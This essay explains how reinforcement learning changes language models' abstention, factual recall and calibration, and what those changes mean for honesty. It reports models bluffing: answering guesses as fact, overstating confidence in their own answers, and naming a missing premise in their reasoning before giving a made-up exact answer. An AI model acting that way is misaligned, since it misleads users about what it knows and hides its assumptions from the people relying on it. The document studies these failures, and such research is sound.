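| **Refusals, unanswerable questions** | | | | |
| Word problems | 1 → 81 | 0 → 4 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 79 |
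| SelfAware (facts) | 1 → 94 | 16 → 35 | 9 → 99 | 1 → 70 |
| Altered competition problems | 1 → 73 | 0 → 1 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 75 |
| **Accuracy, answerable mathematics** | | | | |
| GSM8K | 90 → 88 | 80 → 80 | 90 → 85 | 83 → 79 |
| MATH-500 | 70 → 70 | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 43 → 40 |
| OlympiadBench | 25 → 23 | 23 → 22 | 25 → 23 | 11 → 9 |
| Minerva | 24 → 22 | 17 → 17 | 23 → 19 | 17 → 19 |
| AMC 2023 | 55 → 47 | 57 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 15 → 12 |

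Three of the four models learned to refuse most of the unanswerable questions. The models lost two to four points of accuracy on average across the five mathematics tests. The largest losses were up to ten points on the AMC competition, which has only 40 problems, although the researchers averaged eight attempts at each.

The small mathematics model barely changed when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, but its refusal rate reached about 90% when 30% were. Higher proportions reduced the other models' accuracy more. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's fell from 36% to 25%. The two post-trained models often learned to refuse within the first 50 training steps, while Qwen2.5-7B needed 100 to 150.

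Some of the lost accuracy may come from mistakes in the altered problems. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged that about 87% of the problems o3-mini had altered were properly unanswerable. The rest presumably included some solvable problems, which the reward trained the model to refuse.

The results support the explanation that models stop abstaining because nothing rewards it. Rewarding abstention on a modest number of questions was enough to bring it back, and the recovery spread from mathematics to factual questions, as the loss had.

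Shi and colleagues go further and conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge. The experiment doesn't test that, because nobody could answer its unanswerable questions, whereas an obscure person's birth year is a fact the model hasn't learned. A model could become very good at noticing that a question is missing details and still guess the birth year.

The tests also didn't include any answerable factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of the SelfAware questions, but it might have refused many ordinary factual questions too. The mathematics results show only that the model didn't refuse every mathematics question.

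A later method, *Abstain-R1* (2026), also rewards a model for explaining what is missing. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3, and a correct explanation adds 0.7. But on an answerable question, "I don't know" loses a point, while a wrong answer loses nothing. Birth-year questions are answerable, so this reward would give a model that hasn't learned the year more incentive to guess than a plain right-or-wrong reward would.

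### Whether preference training has the same effect

A right-or-wrong reward gives abstentions and false answers the same score, but preference training can favor either one, so it can discourage abstention less or more than a right-or-wrong reward does. If a judge prefers any year to "I don't know", training makes abstention less likely even on questions the model always gets wrong, where a right-or-wrong reward would have no effect.

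Several studies suggest that judges tend to dislike expressions of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a bias against hedging words in datasets of human preferences. The raters didn't favour emphatic certainty either, which appeared in slightly more of the replies they rejected than of those they preferred. A reward model, trained to predict such ratings, also scored plain statements higher, with an average of 4.03 compared with 0.82 for emphatic ones. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback expressed certainty more often than doubt, while base models and models with only instruction tuning did the opposite.

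*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested preferred replies that stated high confidence. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that all the reward models it tested significantly preferred wrong answers stated directly to wrong answers that expressed uncertainty. When a correct answer expressed uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy at choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%.

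These studies are mostly about hedged answers, and a rater who dislikes "possibly 1931" might still accept a plain "I don't know". But a rater who can't check an obscure person's birth year has little reason to prefer "I don't know" to a specific date, because the date looks more helpful and nothing in the reply shows that it is false.

However, Kalai and colleagues note in their preprint that preference training has reduced some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, possibly because raters can often recognize these as false. Preference training also made Tülu 3 abstain more often.

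Gao and colleagues also tested preference training that based its preferences on how consistently the model answered each question, rather than on human ratings. It raised Llama's abstention rate on NaturalQuestions from 6.0% to 30.7%, and Qwen's from 32.5% to 43.2%. On TriviaQA, which wasn't part of the training, the gain carried over for Llama, whose rate rose from 1.3% to 23.2%, but not for Qwen, whose rate fell from 17.0% to 1.7%.

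## How reinforcement learning makes a model settle on one answer

A right-or-wrong reward moves probability from "unknown" to other replies. If most of it goes to one year, the model settles on that year as its answer. Whether this makes the model more accurate depends on how often the answer it settles on is right.

### Accuracy on facts before and after training

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) measured this on factual questions in *Beyond Reasoning*. Their models answered closed-book, without documents or a search engine, and the prompt asked for "a single entity" with no reasoning first. Another language model judged each answer right or wrong, and that judgment determined the reward. Training used GRPO, with five samples per question and a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001).

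The researchers also removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, so a model couldn't improve its score by memorizing answers during training. On Natural Questions, that was 310 of 3,610 test questions.

The table gives accuracy in percent before and after reinforcement learning:

| Question set | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
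| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

Yang and colleagues label the starting models "Base" in their tables, but all three were already instruction-tuned. The results therefore show how reinforcement learning changes an assistant, and a true base model might respond differently to the same training.

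On the first three question sets, accuracy rose by an average of 10 points. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, gained about as much on Natural Questions, going from 34.6% to 49.6%. Training on one of these three sets also improved accuracy on the other two. SimpleQA was the exception, because the models so rarely answered its questions correctly that the training had almost nothing to reward.

Both columns of scores come from greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. A model that samples at random can become more accurate just by becoming less random, but that can't explain the gain here. Training must have changed which answer the model ranks first, or how it words that answer.

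Wording probably accounts for some of the gain in correct replies. To check the judge, people graded 100 replies from before training and 100 from after. The judge never accepted a reply that the people rejected, but it wrongly rejected 11 replies from before training and 5 from after. Correct replies rose by 14 by the judge's count, from 45 to 59, but by only 8 by the human count, from 56 to 64. A hundred replies are too few for a reliable estimate, but the difference suggests that the trained models also wrote answers that were easier to mark as correct.

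Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found a larger effect of this kind. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA and let it reason before answering. The share of answers that exactly matched the answer key rose by 27.1 points, or by 9.9 points when a second model first extracted the answer from each reply. By this second measure, the share rose by 4.2 points on Natural Questions. The 0.6-point gain on SimpleQA was too small to rule out chance. The reasoning didn't obviously improve. In many of the cases that training fixed, the model gave the right answer earlier.

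### How often the right answer appeared before training

To find out which errors the training fixed, Yang and colleagues drew 128 samples per question from each model before training and counted the right answers. They then looked at the questions that the model had got wrong under greedy decoding, and calculated the share that it got right afterwards. On Natural Questions, these repair rates were:

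| Right answers in 128 earlier samples | Questions repaired |
|---|---|
| None | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

In the bottom row, greedy decoding missed the right answer even though that answer made up more than half of the samples. This can happen because greedy decoding doesn't always find a model's most likely reply. These errors were the easiest to fix.

In the middle row, the right answer made up only about 10% of the samples before training, and training made it the most common answer about half of the time. Even some answers that had never appeared in the samples became the most common. The model could still have given these answers some probability before training, since an answer with a probability of 1% will be missing from 128 samples about 28% of the time.

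Repair rates leave out questions that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards. The accuracy figures include changes in both directions, so the accuracy gains are net gains.

### What pass@k measures

Researchers often describe such changes with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k samples is right. If a model gives the right answer to a question with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

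1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 2%, that is 2% for one sample, 48% for 32 samples and 99% for 256.

After reinforcement learning, one or two samples from a model did as well on Natural Questions as 16 or 32 had before. The gap between the models with and without this training narrowed considerably as the number of samples grew towards 256. Yang and colleagues conclude that the training mostly moved probability to facts the models already held, rather than adding new ones.

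That conclusion is plausible, but the curves alone are weak evidence for it, because a model can also score well at high k by luck. A model that guessed a person's birthday at random would name the right date at least once in 256 samples about half the time. The repaired questions are better evidence, because the model had only one attempt at a fact it hadn't seen during reinforcement learning, and a single guess at an open question is rarely right by luck.

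### Training on the hardest questions

Yang and colleagues also sorted the training questions by how many of the 128 earlier samples were correct, and trained separate models on subsets of equal size. Training only on questions with no correct samples produced, on average, 83% of the gain from the full training set. Training on questions with 3 to 64 correct samples produced 70%, and on questions with 65 or more, 31%. A mix of the first two groups did as well as the full set.

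The researchers summarize this by saying that the hardest questions, about 18% of the training data, drove about 83% of the gain. That wording is too strong, because the percentages for the three subsets add up to 184%. The gains from the subsets must therefore largely overlap, and the percentage for one subset isn't its share of the gain in an ordinary run.

GRPO's scoring helps explain why hard questions are useful. If one of five samples is right, it scores +2 and each of the others scores −0.5. If four are right, each of them scores only +0.5, and if all five are right, nothing changes. Training therefore reinforces a rare correct answer much more strongly than one the model already gives reliably.

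Reinforcement learning can reinforce a correct answer only if the model samples it during training. The models went through the training set eight times, giving 40 samples per question. An answer with a probability of 0.5% has about an 18% chance of appearing at least once in those samples, and the chance grows if training on other questions makes the answer more likely. The average reward on the hardest questions started near zero and rose steadily.

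Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, separated training and test facts even more strictly. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B-Instruct on facts so rare that the person or thing in the question never appeared together with the answer in large text collections. The test facts were common ones that the model had got wrong in three attempts, and they involved different kinds of relation. Accuracy on them rose from 0% to 10.1%. Part of this rise comes from testing only on questions the model had failed, because a model that fails three times will sometimes succeed on the fourth. But supervised fine-tuning on the same data reached only 0.96%, so this selection can explain very little of the gain.

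The two teams disagree about what makes reinforcement learning work. Both tried a simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, in which the model repeatedly samples answers and trains on the correct ones. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't penalize wrong answers. In the study by Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, it reached 9.62%, nearly as much as GRPO. But when Yang and colleagues used it on Llama and Natural Questions, accuracy reached only 36.7%, compared with 46.4% for GRPO, so it is unclear how much the negative feedback matters. Fresh samples clearly matter, since rejection fine-tuning on a single batch of old samples reached just 2.4%.

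### Questions that the models used to decline

Some of the improvement could come from questions that the models had declined to answer. Suppose a model usually answers "unknown" but gives the right year more often than any other year. Training it to stop answering "unknown" would raise its accuracy without changing which year it gives most often.

Yang and colleagues give no abstention rates, so this effect can't be isolated in their results. They asked for a single entity, which probably made abstentions rare. But a model that declined a question in all 128 samples would count as never having produced the right answer, so some of the most surprising repairs might be on questions the model had always declined.

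The experiment by Gao and colleagues with the same Llama and Qwen models gives some idea of how much of the improvement could come from lost abstentions. Llama's wrong answers fell by 11.6 points, so at least that much of its 17.6-point gain must have come from questions it had answered wrongly. Qwen, which had abstained far more often, gained 14 points while its wrong answers became more common, so its entire gain could have come from questions it used to decline. The prompts differed, so these figures don't transfer directly, but they make it unlikely that lost abstentions explain most of Llama's improvement.

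### Sharpening and selection

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning does to the remaining answers. On one account, it sharpens the distribution, so that likely answers become more likely and unlikely ones less so, while their order stays the same. A simple way to sharpen is to raise each probability to a power α greater than 1 and rescale:

p′(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(y)^α

Leaving "unknown" aside, years A, B and C in the birth-year example have probabilities of 50%, 33% and 17%. With α = 4, A rises to 83%, B falls to 16% and C falls to 1%. This helps if A is right, but if C is right, the model has become more confident and less accurate.

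On the other account, training selects right answers, moving probability to them even when a wrong one was more common, so C could overtake A. This is easy to explain for a question in the training set, because the model is rewarded whenever it samples C. For a new question, the model would need some information that favours C and that its answers didn't previously reflect. Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models gave a wrong answer even though the right one was encoded inside them. Training might teach a model to use such information better in general.

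### Evidence from factual questions

Majority voting can test whether reinforcement learning only sharpens the distribution of a model's final answers. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) point out in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* that as α grows, sharpening this distribution eventually puts all the probability on the most common answer. A majority vote over many samples approximates that limit. If reinforcement learning only sharpened the answers, majority voting with the model from before that training should be about as accurate as the trained model.

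Yang and colleagues took majority votes over 32 answers from models that had not had reinforcement learning and found only marginal gains over greedy decoding. Using 8, 16 or 64 answers instead made no meaningful difference. Excluding SimpleQA, reinforcement learning did much better than voting in all nine combinations of model and question set. Since voting already selects a model's most common answer, most of the benefit of reinforcement learning on factual recall seems to come from changing which answer the model is most likely to give.

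Two details weaken the comparison a little. The vote counted answers as the same only if their text matched after some standardization, so different wordings could split the vote for a right answer. A vote can also return an abstention if that is the most common reply, whereas the trained model has learned not to abstain. Neither seems likely to explain a difference of around 10 points in every model. The repair rates also suggest that the difference is real, since a right answer with a 10% share will often have been less common than a wrong one.

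### Power sampling in mathematics

Most of the remaining evidence on this dispute comes from mathematics, where models reason at length and can reach the same answer by many routes. Sharpening has a better record there.

Karan and Du (2025) make the strongest case for it in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They sharpened base models without any training, using a method called power sampling, which applies the formula above to whole replies, including the reasoning. No program can list every possible reply, so the method approximates the result. It writes part of a reply, picks a random point in it, rewrites everything after that point, and then keeps either the old or the new version, favouring the one with the higher probability under the model. With α = 4, this took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

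Lowering the temperature sharpens each token separately rather than the reply as a whole. In the birth-year example, suppose again that all three years begin with the token "19". Sharpening whole replies with α = 4 raises "unknown" from 40% to 72%, because it is the most probable single reply. The corresponding temperature, 0.25, lowers "unknown" to 16% and raises year A to 69%, because the first token "19" has the combined probability of all three years. Sharpening can therefore make abstention more or less likely, depending on whether it is applied to whole replies or to single tokens, whereas a right-or-wrong reward never favours abstention.

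On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature and 74.8% with power sampling. GRPO training raised its score to 78.5%. On programming problems, the base model scored 57.3% with power sampling, while the GRPO model, which was trained only on mathematics, scored 53.7%. Power sampling also gave more varied answers, and its pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, was higher than the trained model's for every k above 1.

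A smaller result also fits the view that the base model can already solve most of the problems. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with a billion weights through training on school mathematics. Its first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Before training, it had already solved 94.5% of the problems at least once in 256 samples, and afterwards it solved 96.9%. Sharpening alone doesn't easily explain the second increase, because sharpening makes rare right answers rarer.

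Power sampling can also make a model commit to an error. Suppose three different solutions lead to the right answer, each with a probability of 15%, and one solution with a probability of 30% leads to a wrong answer. The rest of the probability is spread over many rare replies. The right answer starts with a total probability of 45%, but with α = 4 it falls to about 16%, while the wrong answer rises to about 84%. This happens because the formula favors the most probable single solution rather than the answer with the highest total probability.

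*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) reports this effect on real problems. Using power sampling before a majority vote over eight samples lowered accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 points. In a representative case, the total probability of correct solutions rose, but the probability of the strongest wrong answer rose more. This failure should matter less for a short factual answer, such as a birth year, because it involves no choice between solutions.

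*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that accurate sharpening helped only when the starting model was already reasonably good at the task.

### Replacing a few tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared the two accounts more directly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling with the base model did not consistently improve accuracy on these problems. On the easier MATH-500 set, it recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning in three pairs of models.

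These figures are much lower than Karan and Du's, partly because Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared power sampling with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which is already somewhat sharpened. Long replies were also a problem, with 22.4% of AIME replies never reaching a final answer under power sampling, compared with 12.2% under ordinary sampling. The poor AIME result may therefore reflect a weakness in the sampling method as well as a limit of sharpening.

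The researchers then ran the trained and untrained models side by side. They let the untrained model write the text, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy reached 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from training.

The first word had a surprisingly large effect. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Keeping that opening but using the untrained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models differed brought accuracy to only 14.7%. Most of the remaining gain therefore depended on later tokens that the untrained model would not have ranked first, rather than just on choosing its top-ranked tokens more consistently.

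They also tried adding the word "Wait", which the trained model often wrote before checking its work. Forcing the model to write it at fixed places cut accuracy to 4.5%, so the benefit depended on using such words in the right places.

With 256 samples per problem, the trained and untrained models solved almost the same share, 61.4% and 61.6%. The combination of the two solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the untrained one is not. The result shows that a model can gain most of the accuracy without losing as much variety, though Zhang, Lu and colleagues caution that it doesn't show that reinforcement learning creates new lines of reasoning.

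### Rewarding the right answer or the most common one

In the clearest comparison, Lin, Fang and Yan (*Steepest Paths First*, 2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a small instruction-tuned model, on mathematics problems, changing only the reward. One version was rewarded for giving the right answer, and the other for giving the most common answer in the original model's samples, right or wrong. The most common answer was right on about 63% of the training problems.

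The researchers tested both on 512 other problems. On 121 of these, the original model's most common answer was wrong, but the right one had appeared at least once in 32 samples. On another 82, the right answer had not appeared at all. Accuracy is for single samples, and changes are in percentage points:

| | True reward, step 100 | Majority reward, step 40 | Majority reward, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
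| Accuracy, all 512 problems | +32.5 | +20.0 | +16.9 |
| Pass@32, all 512 problems | +7.4 | +4.3 | −4.9 |
| Accuracy, the 121 problems | +49.9 | +25.5 | +18.8 |
| Original wrong answer, the 121 problems (28% before) | 11% | 22% | 30% |
| Original wrong answer, the 82 problems (22% before) | 13% | 24% | 36% |

With the true reward, the model stopped giving many of its most common wrong answers, which sharpening would have made more common. Greedy decoding accuracy also rose by 22.1 points, which no change of temperature could have achieved. With the majority reward, the model improved at first but then got worse, and by the end it was repeating its old errors more often than before training.

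The majority reward still produced about half of the total gain without using the answer key, and it helped even on problems where the most common answer had been wrong. This is probably because both kinds of training made the model write longer solutions. The test prompt had switched off the model's usual reasoning, and a small change to the weights that mainly lengthened its replies added 13.8 points without any reward. A model that has to name a birth year immediately can't improve by writing a longer solution, so the early success of the majority reward is weak evidence about factual recall.

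Lin and colleagues ran this comparison only once, on a very small model. They also found that when the model could reason normally both before and after training, pass@256 on harder problems hardly changed (92.8% and 93.2%), while single-sample accuracy rose from 61.4% to 68.6%. In mathematics, as in factual recall, training mostly made the model more reliable at giving answers it could already produce with enough attempts. Sharpening doesn't fully describe how training selected among those answers.

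### When commitment fixes an error

If the right answer is the most common one, any kind of sharpening helps a user who sees a single random sample. In the birth-year example, year A would go from 30% of the samples to nearly all. Greedy decoding or a vote could achieve much the same without training, unless it selected "unknown".

If a wrong answer is more common than the right one, sharpening makes the error worse, and only selection can fix it. Reinforcement learning corrects such errors fairly often when the right answer makes up around 10% of the model's answers, but much less often when it almost never appears. If the answer key contains a common mistake, the reward strengthens that mistake, much as the majority reward did.

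If a model has no information that favours the right answer, as with a birthday that never appeared in its training text, training on other questions can't teach it that answer. Of the question sets tested, SimpleQA is the closest to this case. Accuracy on it stayed around 4%, and the reward did not encourage the models to decline the other 96% of questions.

Many questions fall between these cases. On these, a calibrated model is right more often if it always gives its most likely answer, as in greedy decoding, than if it samples at random. But if that answer is right for only half of the questions, the model now gives the same wrong answer every time on the other half, including many that it used to answer correctly in some samples.

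## What commitment does to honesty

Once training has made a model name a year every time, its users can't tell whether a given year is a guess. Suppose the model is asked 100 questions like the birth-year one, and its first, second and third choices are again right a half, a third and a sixth of the time. Sampled once on each question, the base model gives about 23 right years, 37 wrong years and 40 replies of "unknown". If training makes it always give its first choice, it gives 50 right years and 50 wrong ones.

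The years the trained model gives are right 50% of the time, compared with 39% before training. But users have lost two warnings that it may be guessing. It never answers "unknown", and a guess is less likely to change when they ask again. Two samples from the base model differ 70% of the time. If training raises the probability of year A to 87%, as in the earlier calculation with a fairly strong KL penalty, two samples differ only 23% of the time.

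### Error, bluff and evasion

People call a chatbot dishonest for several different failures. An error is a false answer. A bluff is a guess presented as knowledge, and it can turn out to be right. An evasion is a refusal to share something the model knows. In the birth-year example, the kind of failure depends on the model's confidence in year A as well as on the reply:

| Confidence in A | Reply | If A is right | If A is wrong |
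|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | "A" | No failure | Error |
| 50% | "A" | Bluff | Bluff and error |
| 50% | "Probably A, but I'm not sure" | No failure | Error, with a warning |
| 95% | "I don't know" | Evasion | Misstated confidence, but no error |

Training with a right-or-wrong reward should make evasions rare, which is a gain in honesty. But it gives a bluff that happens to be right the same reward as an answer the model knows.

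To call a reply a bluff, we need a measure of the model's confidence, and different measures can give different results. Suppose training has raised agreement on year A to 87%, on questions where A is right half the time. Judged by agreement, the model is no longer guessing but overconfident, and its wrong answers are errors. They are bluffs only if doubt remains elsewhere, such as in the model's internal activity or written reasoning. Whether this training makes a model dishonest or mistaken is therefore partly an empirical question.

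### When a guess is honest

On one view, a guess stated as fact misleads even when it is right. Someone who reads "She was born in 1931" normally assumes that the writer remembers the year or has looked it up. If the writer picked 1931 from three candidates, the sentence gives a false impression of its basis. The reader has no reason to check the date, and if the guess turns out to be right, that encourages them to trust the next unqualified answer.

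Bluffs also make the model's real knowledge less useful. Suppose half of the answers it states without hedging are 95% likely to be right, and the other half are guesses that are 50% likely to be right. A reader who can't tell them apart should give every answer about a 73% chance of being right, which is too low for the first half and too high for the second.

The opposing view is that the request determines whether an answer counts as a promise that it is correct. Nobody in a pub quiz takes an answer that way, and neither should a user who asks for a best guess. Many training prompts are requests of this kind. Yang and colleagues, for example, asked for a single entity and no reasoning, so a model could not add "probably" without breaking the instructions. A model that answers such a prompt with its most likely candidate is doing what it was asked to do.

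Abstaining can also be the less honest choice. A family historian looking for a birth record can use a year that is right half the time, because it suggests which register to open first. Answering "I don't know" withholds that lead, and it is also untrue if the model strongly favours one year. A developer might still prefer the model to abstain, since users complain more readily about false answers than about missing ones. Some abstentions seem to hide usable answers, as Ling and colleagues found with logic questions.

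Both sides should accept "Probably 1931, but I'm not sure". They disagree about unhedged answers to users who never said whether they wanted a guess. The quiz defence is weaker for those answers. It applies to the training prompts, but the habit of guessing can carry over to conversations in which nobody agreed to a quiz, much as it spread to new question sets in the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

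### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents on how their models should behave, and both companies object to bluffing as well as evasion.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values as the basis of the new version, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

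A year earlier, in the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave detailed guidance on uncertainty. Its models were to express doubt whenever this would, or should, change what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could cause serious harm. They were to use everyday phrases by default and percentages only on request. "I don't know" was for cases with no leading guess, and "I think" or "It might be" was for a leading guess that could easily be wrong. Under these rules, the model in the birth-year example should name year A and add that it isn't sure.

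In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. A reply that the pill looks like ibuprofen counts as a violation, but so does "I can't answer that." The model should explain that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the drug.

Another pair of examples concerns MD5 hashes, which are 32-character strings that a program computes from a text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so the model should give it, and adding "If I remember correctly" is a minor fault. The model is unlikely to have memorized the hash of "gremlin", so it should admit that it isn't sure and recommend a suitable tool. Giving a wrong hash with "I believe" is a violation, and giving it without those words is a worse one.

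OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A right-or-wrong reward preserves only one of the four steps in this ranking, the one between a right answer and no answer. A weakness of the ranking is that it depends only on outcomes, so a lucky bluff comes first. The rule about changing what the user does covers that case better, because many users would check a year if they knew it was a guess.

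OpenAI has since updated the document, according to its *Model Release Notes*, with an August 2026 revision that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The October revision then removed much of the detailed style guidance, so it is safer to treat the 2025 examples as illustrations than as current rules. The general approach has probably changed less. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

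In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, to be open about how confident it is, and to avoid deliberate vagueness, though Claude may openly decline to answer. By this standard, bluffing is a fault even when the answer turns out to be right, because Claude's words should match its confidence. More broadly, Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action.

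Such documents describe goals that training may not achieve. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the October revision, quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Confidence in the model's own answers

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is would be to ask it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested how far the reply can be trusted. The study used four-option questions from MMLU and six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, each in a base and a post-trained version.

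The researchers asked about every option in turn, including the three wrong ones, and did so in three ways. In one, they asked whether the answer was correct and read off the probability that the model gave to "true". In the others, the model stated a percentage or chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". Averaged over the six models, the calibration errors were:

| How the model gave its confidence | Base models | Post-trained models in chat format |
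|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Phrase | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Three quarters of the options were wrong, so a model that always answered "100%" would have an error of 0.75. The percentages that the post-trained models gave had errors not much lower than that.

Post-training made every measure worse, in line with its effect on agreement between samples. The base models' probabilities carried a fairly accurate signal, but the models were already bad at putting it into words, and their percentages were poor. Post-training weakened the signal and made the words even less accurate. The study compares base models with finished post-trained ones, so it can't show how much of the decline came from reinforcement learning.

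The team then showed the post-trained models the same question and answer in two formats, with the answer appearing either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The models were more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own, by an average of 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases. The effect varied widely. With phrases, it was under 3 points for the larger Llama model and 46 points for the larger Qwen model.

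The four options exclude one another, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When the options came from the user, the average total was between 135% and 243%.

In this test, the model's "own" answer means any answer placed in its side of the conversation. The researchers inserted all four options there, including ones the model would never have chosen. They suggest that a model implicitly treats its own output as correct, on the assumption that it would otherwise have answered differently. That would explain why it treats even an inserted answer this way. Some of the gap may also come from the wording of the prompts, since one format used "your answer" and the other used "the answer".

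The gap also appeared on questions without options, averaging between 8 and 20 points on school mathematics, common misconceptions and an open-ended version of MMLU. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had it as well, at 8 points for the probability of "true", 11 for percentages and 22 for phrases. Because chatbots are known for agreeing with their users, one might have expected the opposite.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right, which improved calibration without retraining. Part of the improvement on the four-option questions may be trivial, because when most of the answers offered are wrong, lowering confidence in every answer will improve calibration even if the model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's confidence had little clear relation to whether the answer was correct.

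An ordinary user would naturally check for a bluff by asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" right after it answers, but these models overstated their confidence most when asked this way.

### Naming the gap and answering anyway

A model may show doubt in ways other than its stated confidence. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) looked for doubt in a model's written reasoning and internal activity. They studied Qwen3-4B, a post-trained model that reasons before it answers, on 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable questions. Most were mathematical, and some covered history and graduate-level science.

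In a typical unanswerable problem, the price of a payphone call drops to 20 cents a minute after 16 minutes, and the question is how much a 36-minute call costs. The problem omits the price of the first 16 minutes. Models often flag this omission within a few sentences, then assume a price, repeat the same reasoning for thousands of tokens and give an exact total.

Qwen3-4B answered 91% of the answerable questions correctly but abstained on only 47% of the unanswerable ones. A second language model, given each unanswerable question and Qwen3-4B's reasoning but not its final answer, judged that the reasoning explicitly identified a missing premise, an ambiguity or an inconsistency in 316 of 404 cases. Hesitation alone did not count. In 135 of the 316 cases (43%), the final reply still gave an unsupported answer. These 135 cases make up about 63% of the unanswerable questions on which Qwen3-4B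 failed to abstain properly.

Li and Gu also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. On questions the probes weren't trained on, their average AUROC was 0.957, where 1 is a perfect score.

That is strong evidence that the model's activity contains the information, but weaker evidence of hidden knowledge. The probes read the activity just before the reasoning ended. By then the model had usually named the gap in writing, so the probes may have detected that written conclusion.

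Adding two sentences to the prompt, which told the model to answer if it could and to abstain if the question was unanswerable, raised abstention on the unanswerable questions from 47% to 75%. Li and Gu then trained the model to behave the same way without these sentences. They used only the payphone problem, drew 32 replies to it at each of ten training steps, and provided no correct answers. Abstention rose to 86%, and the share of cases in which the model named a gap and then made up an answer fell from 43% to under 5%.

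The probes scored almost the same after this training as before (0.955), so the model had become better at acting when it detected an unanswerable question, but not noticeably better at detecting one. When the researchers put the missing price back into the payphone problem and repeated the training, abstention stayed at 46%, which suggests that the missing information caused the gain. The training modestly reduced accuracy on answerable questions, from 91% to 87%, and the model wrongly abstained on 3% of them, up from none.

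### Dishonesty or a failure to act

If an accountant wrote "opening rate missing" in her notes and then sent the client an exact bill without comment, most people would call that dishonest. A model's written reasoning is the closest thing it has to such notes, and users often can't read it either. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec explains that some of the company's models reason in hidden messages, which users see at most in summary. A user of such a product would get the price of the call and never learn that the model had made up part of it.

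But dishonesty normally involves trying to make someone believe something false, and these results don't show that Qwen3-4B was doing that. It may simply have learned to fill in a missing detail and carry on, which usually works because the word problems in training data nearly always have an answer. Li and Gu attribute this habit to post-training that rewards final answers. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, because they started from the finished model.

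A model can make an assumption as long as it says so. When a user asks about colleges in Rochester, OpenAI wants the model to assume Rochester, New York, and mention that there are other Rochesters. The fault in the payphone case is that the model didn't state its assumption.

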